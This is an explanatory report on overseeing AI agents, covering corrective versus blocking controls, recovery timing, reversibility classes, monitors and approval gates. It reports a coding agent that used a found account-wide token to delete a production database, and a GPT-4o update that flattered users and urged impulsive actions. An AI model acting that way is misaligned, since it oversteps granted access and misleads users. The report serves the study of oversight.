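# Oversight of AI Agents: Methods That Correct Mistakes Afterwards and Methods That Block Them in Advance

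## Two kinds of oversight method and how to tell them apart

An AI *agent* is an AI system that acts with some independence through tools, for example by running code, sending messages or moving money. Each action it requests from outside software is a *tool call*. Oversight of agents means finding, repairing and preventing their mistakes. The people responsible for an agent can let a bad tool call go ahead and correct its effects afterwards, or they can stop it before it takes effect.

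Suppose a company uses one agent for two jobs. On Monday the agent changes the wrong line in a file of program code. The file is under version control, so software keeps every earlier version. A developer notices the fault on Wednesday and restores the old version with one command. If nobody has run the faulty code in the meantime, the only loss is a few minutes of work. On Tuesday the agent emails a customer another customer's account details. Someone notices that on Wednesday too, but by then the recipient has read the email. The company can apologise, ask the recipient to delete the message and change the agent's instructions, but it cannot make the details private again. Only a check that held the email before it was sent could have prevented the disclosure.

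A *corrective method* works after an act, by repairing its effects or preventing a repeat. A *blocking method* can stop an act before it takes effect. Having a reviewer read every outgoing email is a blocking method if she can refuse to send one, even though she may still let a bad one through.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. In an audit, someone checks a system or the records of its past behaviour against a standard. In monitoring, a person or program, called a *monitor*, examines what an agent does and flags suspect behaviour. An *approval gate* is a checkpoint that holds an action until a person or program allows it. Fixed limits restrict in advance what an agent can do. For example, an administrator might give an agent an account that can read a database but cannot change it.

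Methods with the same name can be corrective or blocking, depending on how they are used. A monitor that reads logs of past actions is corrective, but the same software is a blocking method if it checks each tool call before it runs and can refuse it.

### Auditors and weapons researchers

Auditors have long sorted safeguards by timing. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit body of Congress, sets the rules federal agencies follow to guard against error and fraud. GAO's *Federal Internal Control Standards* gives timing as the main difference between preventive and detective controls. A preventive control aims to avoid an unintended event, while a detective control aims to discover the event after it occurs and correct it promptly. For example, an agency uses a preventive control when it verifies a claimant's identity before paying a benefit, and a detective control when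 it reviews past payments and recovers the wrong ones.

According to GAO, the effectiveness of detection depends on how quickly corrective action follows. That action may address the event itself or fix the process that led to it, and an agency can fix the process long after it is too late to address the event. Under GAO's standards, managers consider preventive controls first because these generally make the most cost-efficient use of resources. Where managers cannot put a suitable preventive control in place, they strengthen and speed up detection. GAO gave this priority for prevention new emphasis when it revised the standards in May 2025. The ranking comes from experience with payments and fraud, so it is only a sensible starting point for overseeing AI agents.

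Textbooks usually divide controls that act after the event into two kinds, detective and corrective. A chapter on auditing information systems, eCampusOntario's *The Role, Types, & Evaluation of IS Controls*, lists firewalls and access restrictions as preventive controls, intrusion detection systems and audit logs as detective controls, and backups, software patches and disaster recovery plans as corrective controls. The division is useful because detecting a loss does not by itself reduce it. According to University of Exeter's *Risk and control types*, a detective control needs a corrective control to follow it up.

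Sources differ slightly on when detection happens. The audit firm Schellman, summarising the international security standard ISO/IEC 27002, places preventive controls before a threat occurs, detective controls when it occurs and corrective controls after it. GAO places detection after the unintended event. The difference is probably that Schellman counts from the threat and GAO from the unintended event. An intruder who begins guessing passwords is already a threat, but the unintended event happens only when he gets in, and an alarm between those moments can still keep him out. Similarly, a monitor may detect an agent's planned deletion while the agent is still working towards it, or only after the files are gone.

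*Accountability and Control Over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Verdiesen, Santoni De Sio and Dignum, 2020) classifies control over these weapons by when it happens and who or what exercises it, using a three-by-three grid. The columns are the periods before, during and after a weapon's deployment. The rows are a technical layer (the machine and its feedback mechanisms), a socio-technical layer (the people who operate it) and a governance layer (the institutions that supervise those people). In the socio-technical row, for instance, operators need to set suitable control measures before deployment, understand what the weapon is doing during it, and be able to inspect and account for its behaviour afterwards.

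Verdiesen and colleagues found no process in the literature by which an institution oversees a weapon during deployment. They argue that this gap also weakens the later review, because no independent body has followed events and can confirm that the conduct happened as described. The same applies to any corrective method, since investigators depend on what somebody recorded at the time.

### Control and oversight

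Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, adapted this grid to AI systems in general. They argue that regulators and standards bodies rely on "human oversight" without a settled meaning for it, and cite the EU AI Act and the risk management framework of the US standards institute NIST as examples. They use "supervision" as the umbrella term and divide it into *control* and *oversight*, so their "oversight" is narrower than the everyday term.

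Control, in their sense, is operational and acts before or during a system's operation to prevent failures. On the weapons grid, it covers the technical and socio-technical rows in the first two columns, which make up four of the nine cells. Oversight covers the rest, which includes everything that happens after operation and everything at the level of policy and governance, at any time.

Control requires either that somebody define beforehand what the system may do or that a person judge it in real time. Manheim and Homewood use a car's fuel injector as an example of the first option. It runs far too fast for a person to supervise, but engineers can describe the relevant conditions completely and build in the limits. They think adequate controls are impossible to design where the context changes or the range of possible actions is open, at least until researchers can build reliable models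 of the world with provable guarantees. General-purpose agents fit that description much more closely than fuel injectors do.

Oversight can be active, with people involved in real time, or passive, with nobody watching continuously. Separately, it can be preventive, remedial or non-reactive. An anomaly detector that alerts a person when something looks odd is passive and preventive. Red-teaming, in which testers attack a system before release to find its faults, is active and preventive. Remedial oversight includes correcting wrong decisions, letting people appeal to a human reviewer, and making someone liable for the damage. Accident and near-miss reporting also belongs with the methods used after the event. It may not fix anything in the case reported, but it can give managers a reason to reduce risk, help a firm avoid repeating a failure, and warn other firms.

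The typology's most useful claim is that preventive oversight needs control to have any effect. Suppose a red team finds that the company's agent leaks account details in three of every hundred test emails. That finding prevents leaks only once a developer cuts the agent's access to those details or adds a check that can block outgoing emails. Likewise, an anomaly alert prevents harm only if the person who receives it can intervene in time. Exeter's rule about detection and follow-up applies here too, but at an earlier point in the process.

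The typology is a limited guide to whether a given harm will happen, though, because it sorts by time and organisational level at once. Red-teaming before release and a liability claim years later both count as oversight, so the label alone does not show whether a judgement comes before the damage. Manheim and Homewood class RLHF as control in advance because it shapes a model before people use it. That placement is open to dispute, since people rate the outputs after the model produces them.

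### The inspector at the end of the line

Some disputes of this kind depend on where the system's boundary lies. Manheim and Homewood describe an automated production line with a human inspector who passes or rejects what it makes. The same inspection can be classified in two ways. If the system includes only the machines, the inspector examines its finished output from outside, and her rejections are remedial oversight of the production process. If the system also includes her, its output is only what she passes, and she is a human control inside it.

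They treat the choice as a management decision about how to document supervision, and insist that it matters because it can affect how people run the system. They make the same argument about reasoning models, which are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. Such a model may produce an unacceptable idea in those steps and filter it out of the answer. This looks like correction after the fact if the system is defined as the underlying language model, but it is control during operation if the system is defined as the whole reasoning model. They prefer the second reading.

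The boundary is less a matter of choice for a person who might suffer harm. Suppose the production line makes brake discs and the inspector throws out a cracked one. She has blocked the harm to drivers, because no driver will ever depend on that disc. But the factory had already spent steel and labour on it, so she rejected it too late to prevent that loss. The same inspection is a blocking method for one harm and a corrective method for another. "Blocking" and "corrective" therefore describe a method in relation to a particular harm, and "takes effect" has to refer to the moment when that harm begins.

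If an email program holds every message for thirty seconds, an agent's tool call may return "sent" before the customer has received anything. A monitor that cancels the message at second twenty has blocked the disclosure, even if the agent's log records the message as sent.

### The timing test

Correction can undo a given act only if

*detection delay + response time < recovery window.*

The *detection delay* is the time between an act and the moment someone or something recognises it as a mistake. The *response time* runs from that moment until the reversal or containment is complete. The *recovery window* is the time after the act during which its harm can still be reversed or contained. If the detection delay and the response time add up to more than the recovery window, correction can at best help prevent a repeat. Even if they fit within the window, correction may fail because nobody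 has both the authority and the means to act, or it may reverse only part of the harm.

The test combines several factors that Manheim and Homewood treat separately. They write that once a failure is discovered, the main limit on retrospective oversight is the ability to reverse or mitigate the consequences, and that latency and speed of repair are also critical. Their example of success is bank fraud, which banks sometimes discover only after the event but early enough to reverse the transaction.

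Suppose a bank allows 24 hours to recall a transfer, and the company's staff need three hours to confirm a mistake and get the recall through. If an automated check flags a wrong transfer after two hours, the recall is complete five hours after the transfer, well within the limit. If a person instead reviews all transfers at nine each morning, a wrong transfer made at three on Monday afternoon waits 18 hours for review, and the recall is complete after 21 hours, still in time. A wrong transfer made at ten on Monday morning waits 23 hours, so the recall would take 26 hours in total, too late to get the money back.

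With this schedule, the company can recover a wrong transfer only if the reviewer sees it within 21 hours. If the agent makes transfers evenly around the clock, a daily review lets the company recover those made in 21 of every 24 hours, or seven in eight, provided the reviewer spots them. A weekly review by equally capable staff lets it recover only those made in the last 21 of 168 hours, or one in eight. Reviewing the other seven in eight happens too late to recover the money, but it can still lead to a better rule about transfers.

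Now suppose that the agent deletes a database that has no backup, and that the storage system makes the deletion final after five seconds. A monitoring program raises an alarm in two seconds, and an engineer who is already at her desk needs another minute to respond. The deletion is final long before the 62 seconds are up, and neither a more careful engineer nor a more accurate alarm would change that. A program that detects the deletion and cancels it within three seconds would be just fast enough. An approval gate removes the time limit because the data stay in place while the request waits for approval, but it adds a delay.

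The company could also lengthen the window. If the storage system keeps deleted data for 30 days, even a weekly review is fast enough for this deletion, since seven days plus three hours is well under 30 days.

Blocking methods that do not hold an action while it is checked also depend on timing. A monitor that watches an agent while it works has to detect a problem and stop the agent before the harm begins. Manheim and Homewood describe the failure as a speed mismatch, in which harm occurs before the control system can react or, where a person is involved, before she can understand the situation and react. A person with a stop button may therefore be unable to stop a fast agent in time.

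Detection and repair also have to work often enough. Manheim and Homewood suggest measuring supervision by multiplying the rates of coverage, detection and remediation. If the daily reviewer sees 90 per cent of transfers and recognises 80 per cent of the wrong ones among them, and the company recovers seven in eight of those, the most that timing allows, the product is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.63. So 37 of every 100 wrong transfers stay uncorrected. For the deletion that becomes final before anyone can respond, the remediation rate is zero, so the product is zero however good the coverage and detection are.

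Preventing a repeat also takes time, and an agent can do a lot in that time. If an agent sends 50 faulty emails an hour, and it takes six hours for someone to notice and two more for a developer to fix the fault, the agent will have sent 400 by the time it is fixed. If each email discloses something private, the correction protects only later customers.

The table below gives the usual place of each method and a change in its use that would move it to the other side.

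| Method | Usual place | What would move it to the other side |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Corrective: people rate outputs that already exist, and training changes later ones | Developers finish the training before release, and the model then declines a harmful act that it would otherwise have carried out |
| Audit | Corrective: auditors examine past acts | Auditors examine the system before release and have the power to hold the release back |
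| Monitoring | Corrective: the alarm reaches someone after the act | The monitor can pause the agent or cancel the tool call before the harm begins |
| Approval gate | Blocking: the action waits for a verdict | The agent goes ahead while the request is pending, or reviewers sign off on batches of completed actions |
| Fixed limits | Blocking: the agent lacks the access or permission to perform the act | The operator compares actions with the limit only afterwards, as with a spending cap that staff check against last month's accounts |

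## When an agent's action can be undone

The timing test takes the length of the recovery window as given, but the window for the same tool call can be a month, a few seconds or none. It depends on what the agent did, who is trying to reverse it, and what the surrounding systems kept.

A deleted email, unlike a sent one, can be restored if a program saved a copy. Whether an action can be undone also depends on the level of access. An administrator with full access to a file system can often restore earlier versions of its files, while a program that uses Gmail as an ordinary client can do only what Gmail allows. For programs with such limited access, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) suggest in *GoEX* that the software running the agent save its own copy of an email before the agent deletes it.

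The same request from an agent, such as closing a browser tab, can be reversible in one environment but not in another, and it can be hard to guess which. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, entered text in a web form, closed the tab without saving, and reopened it with the browser's own restore function. Chromium and Firefox restored the text in a plain text box, but Safari restored an empty box. When the form used a rich-text editor instead, all three browsers lost the text. The browsers themselves may not explain Safari's different result, because they operated Safari through its desktop interface and the other two through automation.

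An action is *reversible* if someone has the authority and means to fully restore the state that existed before it. If nobody does, *compensation* may still help. Compensation is a later action, such as a refund, that offsets the first without fully restoring the earlier state.

### Three requirements for exact restoration

Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for restoring a state exactly:

1. Somebody or something recorded the earlier state in full, either in a version history or in a copy made just before the act.
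2. The person or program responsible for the act can already write that state back, without anyone else's intervention.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An audit log may meet only the first requirement. It can show a customer's previous address, but the agent may lack permission to restore it, and a courier may already have driven to the wrong house.

They build five classes, R0 to R4, from these requirements. They also published a registry that assigns a class to each of 536 tools on 20 servers. The servers use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to outside software.

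| Class | What recovery takes | Example from the registry | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the call changes nothing outside | Reading the changes that await a commit in Git, a version-control program | 333 |
| R1, restorable | The actor restores the recorded state, which no outsider has seen | Committing changes in Git | 31 |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable state at a bounded cost | Creating a database table | 18 |
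| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unbounded effort; changes to access, credentials or availability also belong here | Clearing the changes that await a commit in Git | 39 |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing works: the call disclosed something, destroyed it for good or had another effect that nobody can recall or compensate | Running a query that changes a database | 115 |

The worst effect of a call determines its class, and a tool gets the class of its broadest use unless a rule identifies a safer one. A query that changes a database therefore starts at R4, even though many such queries are harmless. Unknown tools also start at R4. An operator can lower a file edit to R1 by having the file copied before each edit, but if the copy fails, the edit returns to its original class. No such arrangement can lower the class of a disclosure, so an email deliberately sent to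 an outsider stays at R4 even if the sender can delete the stored message afterwards.

Waghmare and Sufi designed the classes to feed an approval gate, which by default asks a person about anything from R2 up.

### The PocketOS deletion

An incident in April 2026 showed why the second requirement matters. PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April, according to the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page, a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database. The agent was working on a task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing.

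The agent had found an access token on the user's machine. The token carried rights over the whole account at Railway, which hosted the database, and the agent used it to request the deletion of a storage volume. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that this deleted the database along with all volume-level backups. Railway already delayed deletions made in its web dashboard by 48 hours, but not those made through the programming interface that the agent used.

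According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), Railway at first indicated that it could recover neither the database nor any backup. On 27 April Crane posted that Railway's chief executive had just told him the data was back. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab also writes that the company recovered the database and that the customer is running again with all its data. The recovery, apparently complete, came about three days after the deletion.

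Railway keeps off-site "disaster backups" of its customers' data in case a data centre fails. The deletion had cascaded through Railway's records and made these backups look unavailable in the interface. They still existed, but PocketOS couldn't restore them itself and had to wait for Railway's staff. The deletion was therefore R3 on Waghmare and Sufi's scale, although it must have looked like R4 to Crane. Recovering the data also couldn't undo the disruption to the rental firms, which had to work without the software in the meantime.

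Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through the programming interface and now also delays deleting backups. A customer who notices such a deletion within two days can reverse it without waiting for Railway's staff.

Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, a report on the Russian site SecurityLab, describes a July case at another company in which Claude Opus 5 confused a production environment with a test one and wiped a database. The backups restored only part of the data.

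Backups have to survive the failures they are meant to repair, and so do agents' own logs. *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) describes an agent framework that keeps its plugins, sessions and recovery records in a single running process. When the experimenters injected a fault, the framework lost every affected session.

### How reliable the labels are

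An operator who wants to treat reversible and irreversible calls differently has to know which are which. Waghmare and Sufi drafted their registry with AI assistance, and then Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools. He rated 148 and left two undecided for lack of evidence. His ratings matched the registry for only 75 tools. He rated another 67 as harder to undo than the registry indicated, and six as easier.

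Sufi's ratings differed from the registry's mostly in the middle of the scale. They matched for 28 of 34 tools in R0 and 30 of 34 in R4, but for only one of 31 in R1. He moved 15 of the other 30 to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. Unreliable labels are a problem in R1 because it is the class in which an agent may change something without asking first. The differences came partly from assumptions about whether outsiders would see a change and who could carry out the recovery, which a tool's description rarely makes clear.

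The match rate of 51 per cent is not an estimate of the registry's accuracy. Sufi is a co-author, and for 139 of the 148 ratings he approved suggestions from an AI system in batches. Some of those suggestions were wrong. The sample also included every R1 and R2 tool, so it over-represents the hard cases. If the sample had the same mix of classes as the registry, the same match rates for each class would give agreement of about 74 per cent. Roughly one tool in four would still have two different labels from people who wrote the definitions.

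Tool makers' own labels do not solve the problem. The Model Context Protocol lets a maker label a tool as, for example, read-only or destructive. Waghmare and Sufi translated these labels into their classes for 481 tools, and the result differed from the registry's class for 118 of them. The translation never produces R2, because the labels cannot express compensation.

### Restoring the old state can destroy later work

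Undoing an action can be unsafe even with a complete backup and full authority. Waghmare and Sufi had a program edit a text file, sometimes let a second writer change it afterwards, and then tried three ways of undoing the first edit. They repeated each test on four versions of the file.

Restoring the saved copy worked every time when nobody had changed the file after the agent's edit. When the second writer had changed another paragraph, restoring the copy erased that change in all four tests. A more cautious procedure, which restores the copy only if the file is unchanged, preserved the later work but did not remove the mistake. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version, worked best. It removed the agent's edit and kept the later one. When both edits were on the same line, the merge stopped and left the file for a person to sort out.

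In one Git test, the agent committed a change and a contributor committed another on top of it. The experimenters then used the usual undo, which moves the branch back by one commit. This removed the contributor's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place, although the contributor's file was still on disk. In another test, the agent's commit completed a merge of two lines of work. Undoing that commit restored the files but lost the markers Git uses to track an unfinished merge.

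The database tests used SQLite, a small database program. An agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and the experimenters undid the agent's work by deleting the table. This also deleted the other person's row, but the database matched its original state exactly, so an automatic comparison with that state would have shown a perfect recovery.

A narrower undo worked better. When an agent had overwritten a value in one row, the experimenters restored the old value only if the row still held the agent's value. This fixed the row and preserved edits to other rows. If somebody had changed the same row since, the undo did nothing.

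These tests are small, with two versions of each Git and SQLite scenario, and Waghmare and Sufi chose the scenarios to probe weak points. They show that the failures can happen, but not how often. They still complicate the timing test, because a company may stop wanting to restore a backup long before it expires. If the company keeps backups for 30 days and finds a mistake in a shared database after three weeks, restoring the backup would erase three weeks of everyone's work. The company may prefer to live with the mistake or repair it by hand.

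### Checkpoints and compensating actions

A *checkpoint* is a saved state that a system can return to. Databases have a similar feature called a *transaction*, a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. Until the transaction commits, a single command can roll back all of the changes. An agent could in principle do an entire task inside one transaction, but other users might then have to wait for it to finish before using the same data.

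*Sagas*, a 1987 paper by Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem, proposed splitting a long database transaction into a series of short ones, together called a saga. Each short transaction commits on its own and has a compensating action meant to undo it. If a later step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order. For example, if an agent books a flight and then a hotel but finds that no hire car is available, it cancels the hotel and then the flight. The traveller again has no bookings, but the airline may have kept a fee, and another customer may have seen the last seat as taken for a few minutes.

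GoEX, a program that executes the actions a language model proposes, offers two ways to undo changes to a database. The first, "versioning", holds a transaction open until the user commits it or rolls it back. Rolling back is guaranteed to undo the change, but holding the transaction open slows other users' work. Versioning also resembles a blocking method, because the database does not finalise the change until the user approves it. The second, "reversal", lets the change go through and asks the language model to write an operation that would reverse it. Other users don't have to wait, but the model may write an incorrect reversal.

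To catch bad reversals, GoEX first tries the action and its reversal in an isolated container, on a miniature version of the database produced by the model. The user then sees whether the original contents came back. Because the model writes both the reversal and the test, a mistaken assumption about the database can affect both. For requests to outside services, GoEX keeps a table of known reversals and records whether each new one worked. Patil and colleagues describe this approach as letting the model "be wrong at most once", which is reasonable for a chat message but not for a production database. For critical uses, developers can fill in the table beforehand and restrict the agent to the calls listed in it.

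They favor undo because people find it easier to judge a result than a proposed piece of code. They compare this with tasting a cake instead of checking the recipe, but concede that for an audit report it may be better to check the process. When an action can't be undone, such as sending an email that can no longer be recalled after a certain time, they propose limiting the damage, for instance by letting the agent read email but not send it.

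*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes two later systems that apply the saga idea to longer tasks. In SagaLLM, by Edward Chang and Longling Geng, a language model writes the compensating actions while it plans the workflow, and the system runs them in reverse order if something fails. STRATUS, by Yinfang Chen and colleagues, repairs faults in cloud services. It divides each repair into limited transactions, each with a checkpoint, and uses a measure of severity to decide whether to keep the result. If the result is rejected, an "undo agent" reverses the actions taken, starting with the most recent.

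One task often changes several systems, such as local files, a database and a web service, and no single checkpoint covers them all. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes attaching one identifier to every change the task makes, in any system. A coordinating program could then abort the task by restoring a snapshot in systems that keep versions and running a compensating action in those that don't. When several agents share data, the program must also avoid undoing one agent's work while reversing another's, a problem Waghmare and Sufi encountered with files and tables. How finely to divide a long task for rollback remains an open question.

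Rolling back an agent is easier than undoing its actions. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) distinguish what an agent knows from what it has changed in the world. A program can always restore the agent's memory to an earlier step, but they point out that even a better planner can't unsend an email. They argue that how hard it is to undo an agent's work depends on the actions already taken, not on the agent's ability. They therefore suggest changing the tools or leaving irreversible steps until last.

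One four-class scheme lists a sent email as compensable, since the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi class an email to an outsider as irreversible. The classifications differ because they reflect different harms. A correction can fix a wrong meeting time, but it cannot undo the disclosure of another customer's account details.

### Agents that try to recover

An agent that has an undo mechanism may not use it correctly during a failure. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents cope when a tool does its work but the confirmation gets lost. For example, an agent that requests a payment and receives no confirmation cannot tell whether the money has gone, and it may pay twice if it tries again.

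Each task ran twice under matching conditions, once normally and once with a lost confirmation. Two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, completed 83.5 per cent of the normal runs. On tasks they could do normally, they recovered in 46.7 per cent of the runs with the fault. When the system simply retried the call, it duplicated an outside effect in 53.3 per cent of trials. Two newer commercial models, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, did no better. Together they completed about 79 per cent of normal runs, but with simple retries they recovered from the fault in only about 21 per cent.

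Changing the services the agents called helped most. An *idempotency key* is a label attached to a request so that the server can recognise a repeat and ignore it. When Sah and colleagues made every server in the 12 test tasks support these keys, the commercial models recovered in 97 per cent of cases and duplicated nothing.

In four tasks where a fault interrupted a change halfway, retrying never succeeded, with or without the keys. Checking the state first rescued one task, a cloud deployment, but failed on the other three. In the Git task, a leftover lock file stopped the agent from continuing. These experiments tested technical faults in simulated services, so they do not measure how well an agent repairs its own bad decisions. But an agent assigned to clean up after itself will probably fail sometimes too.

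There is still little research on recovery. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works related to agents with lasting memory and other stored state. It finds far more attention to storing and retrieving that state than to recovering it, and calls rollback "the rarest capability".

### POLAR: looking for the way back first

The systems above mostly arrange for recovery and then let the agent act. Before a proposed call runs, POLAR, a program by Kang and colleagues, looks for a way to undo it and blocks the call if it finds none that is good enough.

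POLAR starts from rules that a human expert has written for each tool that changes something. A rule may name another tool that exactly reverses the first, a condition under which an action can reverse itself, or a compensating action and the loss it leaves behind. Two other kinds of rule mark an action as irreversible because it uses up something irreplaceable or reaches the outside world. POLAR also tracks the database's current state, which it rebuilds from actual records at every turn.

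When an agent proposes one or more calls, POLAR works backwards from the last one, looking for a rule that would undo each call. It scores each undo step from 0 to 1. An exact reversal scores *w*, the expert's confidence in the rule. A conditional reversal scores *w* if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. Compensation scores *w* × (1 − *loss*), where *loss* is a number the expert has set for that kind of cost. An irreversible step scores 0. The whole sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. If that score is below 0.80, POLAR blocks the calls and replaces the agent's message with a fixed refusal.

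Suppose an airline's AI agent proposes to change the number of bags on a reservation, move the passenger to a later flight and email her a travel certificate. The figures for the flight change are invented.

| Proposed call | Way back | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the bags | Change them again on the same reservation | 0.99 × 1 | 0.99 |
| Change the flight | Rebook the old flight and pay the fare difference | 0.95 × (1 − 0.10) | 0.855 |
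| Email the certificate | None, because the email leaves the company | 0 | 0 |

If the agent proposes only the first two calls, the lowest step score is 0.855 and POLAR lets them through. With the email included, the lowest score falls to zero and POLAR blocks all three. An average would have obscured the email's zero because the other two calls score well. The result also depends on the expert's numbers. If she had set the loss for rebooking at 0.20 instead of 0.10, the flight change would have scored 0.76 and failed even without the email.

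Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Adding POLAR raised the average task reward, measured from 0 to 1, in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and domain. On airline tasks, the reward rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for the four weaker models but fell by 0.07 and 0.12 for the two stronger ones. On shop tasks, it fell for five of the six models, by as much as 0.24.

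POLAR treats returns and exchanges as effects on the outside world, so it blocked them. This plausibly explains the shop results, since returning things is a large part of what a shop's customers want. In the airline domain, POLAR often blocked flight changes because it could not work out a complete way to undo them.

It is also unclear whether the search for a way to undo actions produced the gains. In a separate experiment with one model on airline tasks, Kang and colleagues switched off every rule except those for exact reversals. The airline tasks have no such rules, so POLAR then blocked nearly every change. Reward rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 under the full set of rules. A weak agent may do better simply because it is blocked from making most changes.

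Task reward records whether the agent completed the task as the benchmark required, so it also does not measure prevented harm. POLAR blocked 1,745 decisions in the tests, but nobody labelled which would have hurt a customer and which were legitimate requests. Kang and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that POLAR never carries out the undo steps it finds. If an expert forgets to mark a tool as irreversible while another rule still lists a way to undo it, POLAR may approve the call. POLAR's practical merit for now is that it gives a reason for each refusal, which a person can check and correct.

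### How many actions are irreversible

If irreversible calls are rare, an operator might hope to handle them separately and correct mistakes in the rest afterwards. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents had made through the company's public interface. Anthropic's model Claude classified the calls, and only 0.8 per cent, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

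In Waghmare and Sufi's registry, 21 per cent of tools fall in R4. Both figures can be right. The registry counts each tool once, however often agents use it, and rates it by its broadest effect. Anthropic's sample counts individual calls, and an agent may read a hundred files for every message it sends. Tasks with many repeated calls, such as file edits, therefore weigh more heavily in the sample. Nearly half of the sample was also software engineering, where version control makes many mistakes easy to undo.

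Irreversible calls can account for most of the expected harm even when they are rare, because harm also depends on how much damage each mistake does. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 calls, eight of them irreversible, and one call in a hundred of either kind is a mistake. A reversible mistake costs £5 to put right, and an irreversible one does £10,000 of damage. The expected loss is about £50 from the 992 reversible calls and £800 from the eight irreversible ones, so less than one per cent of the calls account for 94 per cent of the expected loss.

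The share of tasks with an irreversible step is also likely to be higher than the share of calls that are irreversible. If irreversible calls were distributed randomly, a task of 100 calls would have a 55 per cent chance of containing at least one. They probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so the figure for a given agent could be far lower or far higher.

Anthropic acknowledges weaknesses in the data. Claude supplied the labels, and the researchers could not inspect the underlying records for privacy reasons. Some of the calls came from tests with no real stakes. Claude also judged each call without seeing the full system around it, which often determines whether anyone can undo the call. For example, the request that deleted PocketOS's volume would have looked the same a week later, but by then Railway would have held it for 48 hours.

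## Training from feedback when single errors are cheap

Even when nobody can undo an agent's mistake, its developers can train the agent not to repeat it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known way to do this. It suits an agent that makes many similar decisions, none of which matters much on its own, such as how to word a reply to a customer.

### How RLHF works and where mistakes enter

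Developers start with a base model, which has learned to continue text by training on a very large amount of it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company first fine-tunes this model on examples of ideal responses, which people or existing models have written. In its usual form, RLHF then runs in a cycle:

1. The model writes two or more responses to the same prompt.
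2. People compare the responses and choose the one they prefer.
3. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the *reward model*, which gives each response a score.
4. The first model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Researchers call this the *policy update*, because a model's policy is the rule by which it chooses what to do.
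5. The developers test the updated model and release it.
6. Users' reactions and newly discovered faults supply material for the next round.

If the reward model scores response A at *r*<sub>A</sub> and response B at *r*<sub>B</sub>, the usual design predicts that a person will prefer A with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>). Equal scores mean an even chance, a one-point lead means 73 per cent, and a three-point lead means 95 per cent. The scores therefore reflect what raters tend to choose, which may differ from what is true or safe. OpenAI combines several reward signals, including ones for correctness, helpfulness, safety and popularity with users, and their weights help determine how the model behaves after training.

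Suppose the company from the earlier examples trains its agent on customer emails. A rater compares two replies about a refund, one that confidently gives the wrong deadline and one that gives the right deadline with a caveat, and picks the confident one. If many raters do the same, the reward model learns to score confidence highly, and the policy update may make the agent overconfident about warranties and delivery dates too. The agent can also make mistakes when the raters have made none, for example when customers start asking about something that no comparison covered.

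A fault in the agent lasts until someone notices it, collects new comparisons, retrains the agent, tests it and releases it. If noticing takes two weeks and the rest takes three, an agent that answers 200 emails a day will have sent 7,000 replies before the new version is released. If one reply in a hundred gives a wrong deadline, about 70 customers will have received one by then.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

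In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode adds that it endorsed harmful statements.

The GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI wrote in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

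OpenAI had a chance to stop the update before release. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used for release decisions tracked sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' positive response. The trial was a weak check for sycophancy because, like the new reward signal, it depended on what users liked at the time.

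The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the behaviour was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days. It would probably have lasted much longer if OpenAI had needed to retrain the model instead of restoring the old version.

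ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. If each had received one reply a week from the updated model, the model would have sent more than 200 million replies between Friday and Monday. Restoring the old version fixed later replies but did nothing for a user who had already acted on an impulsive suggestion. OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when user trials go well, so it may use what it learned from this correction to block the next faulty update.

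### Christiano's low-stakes argument

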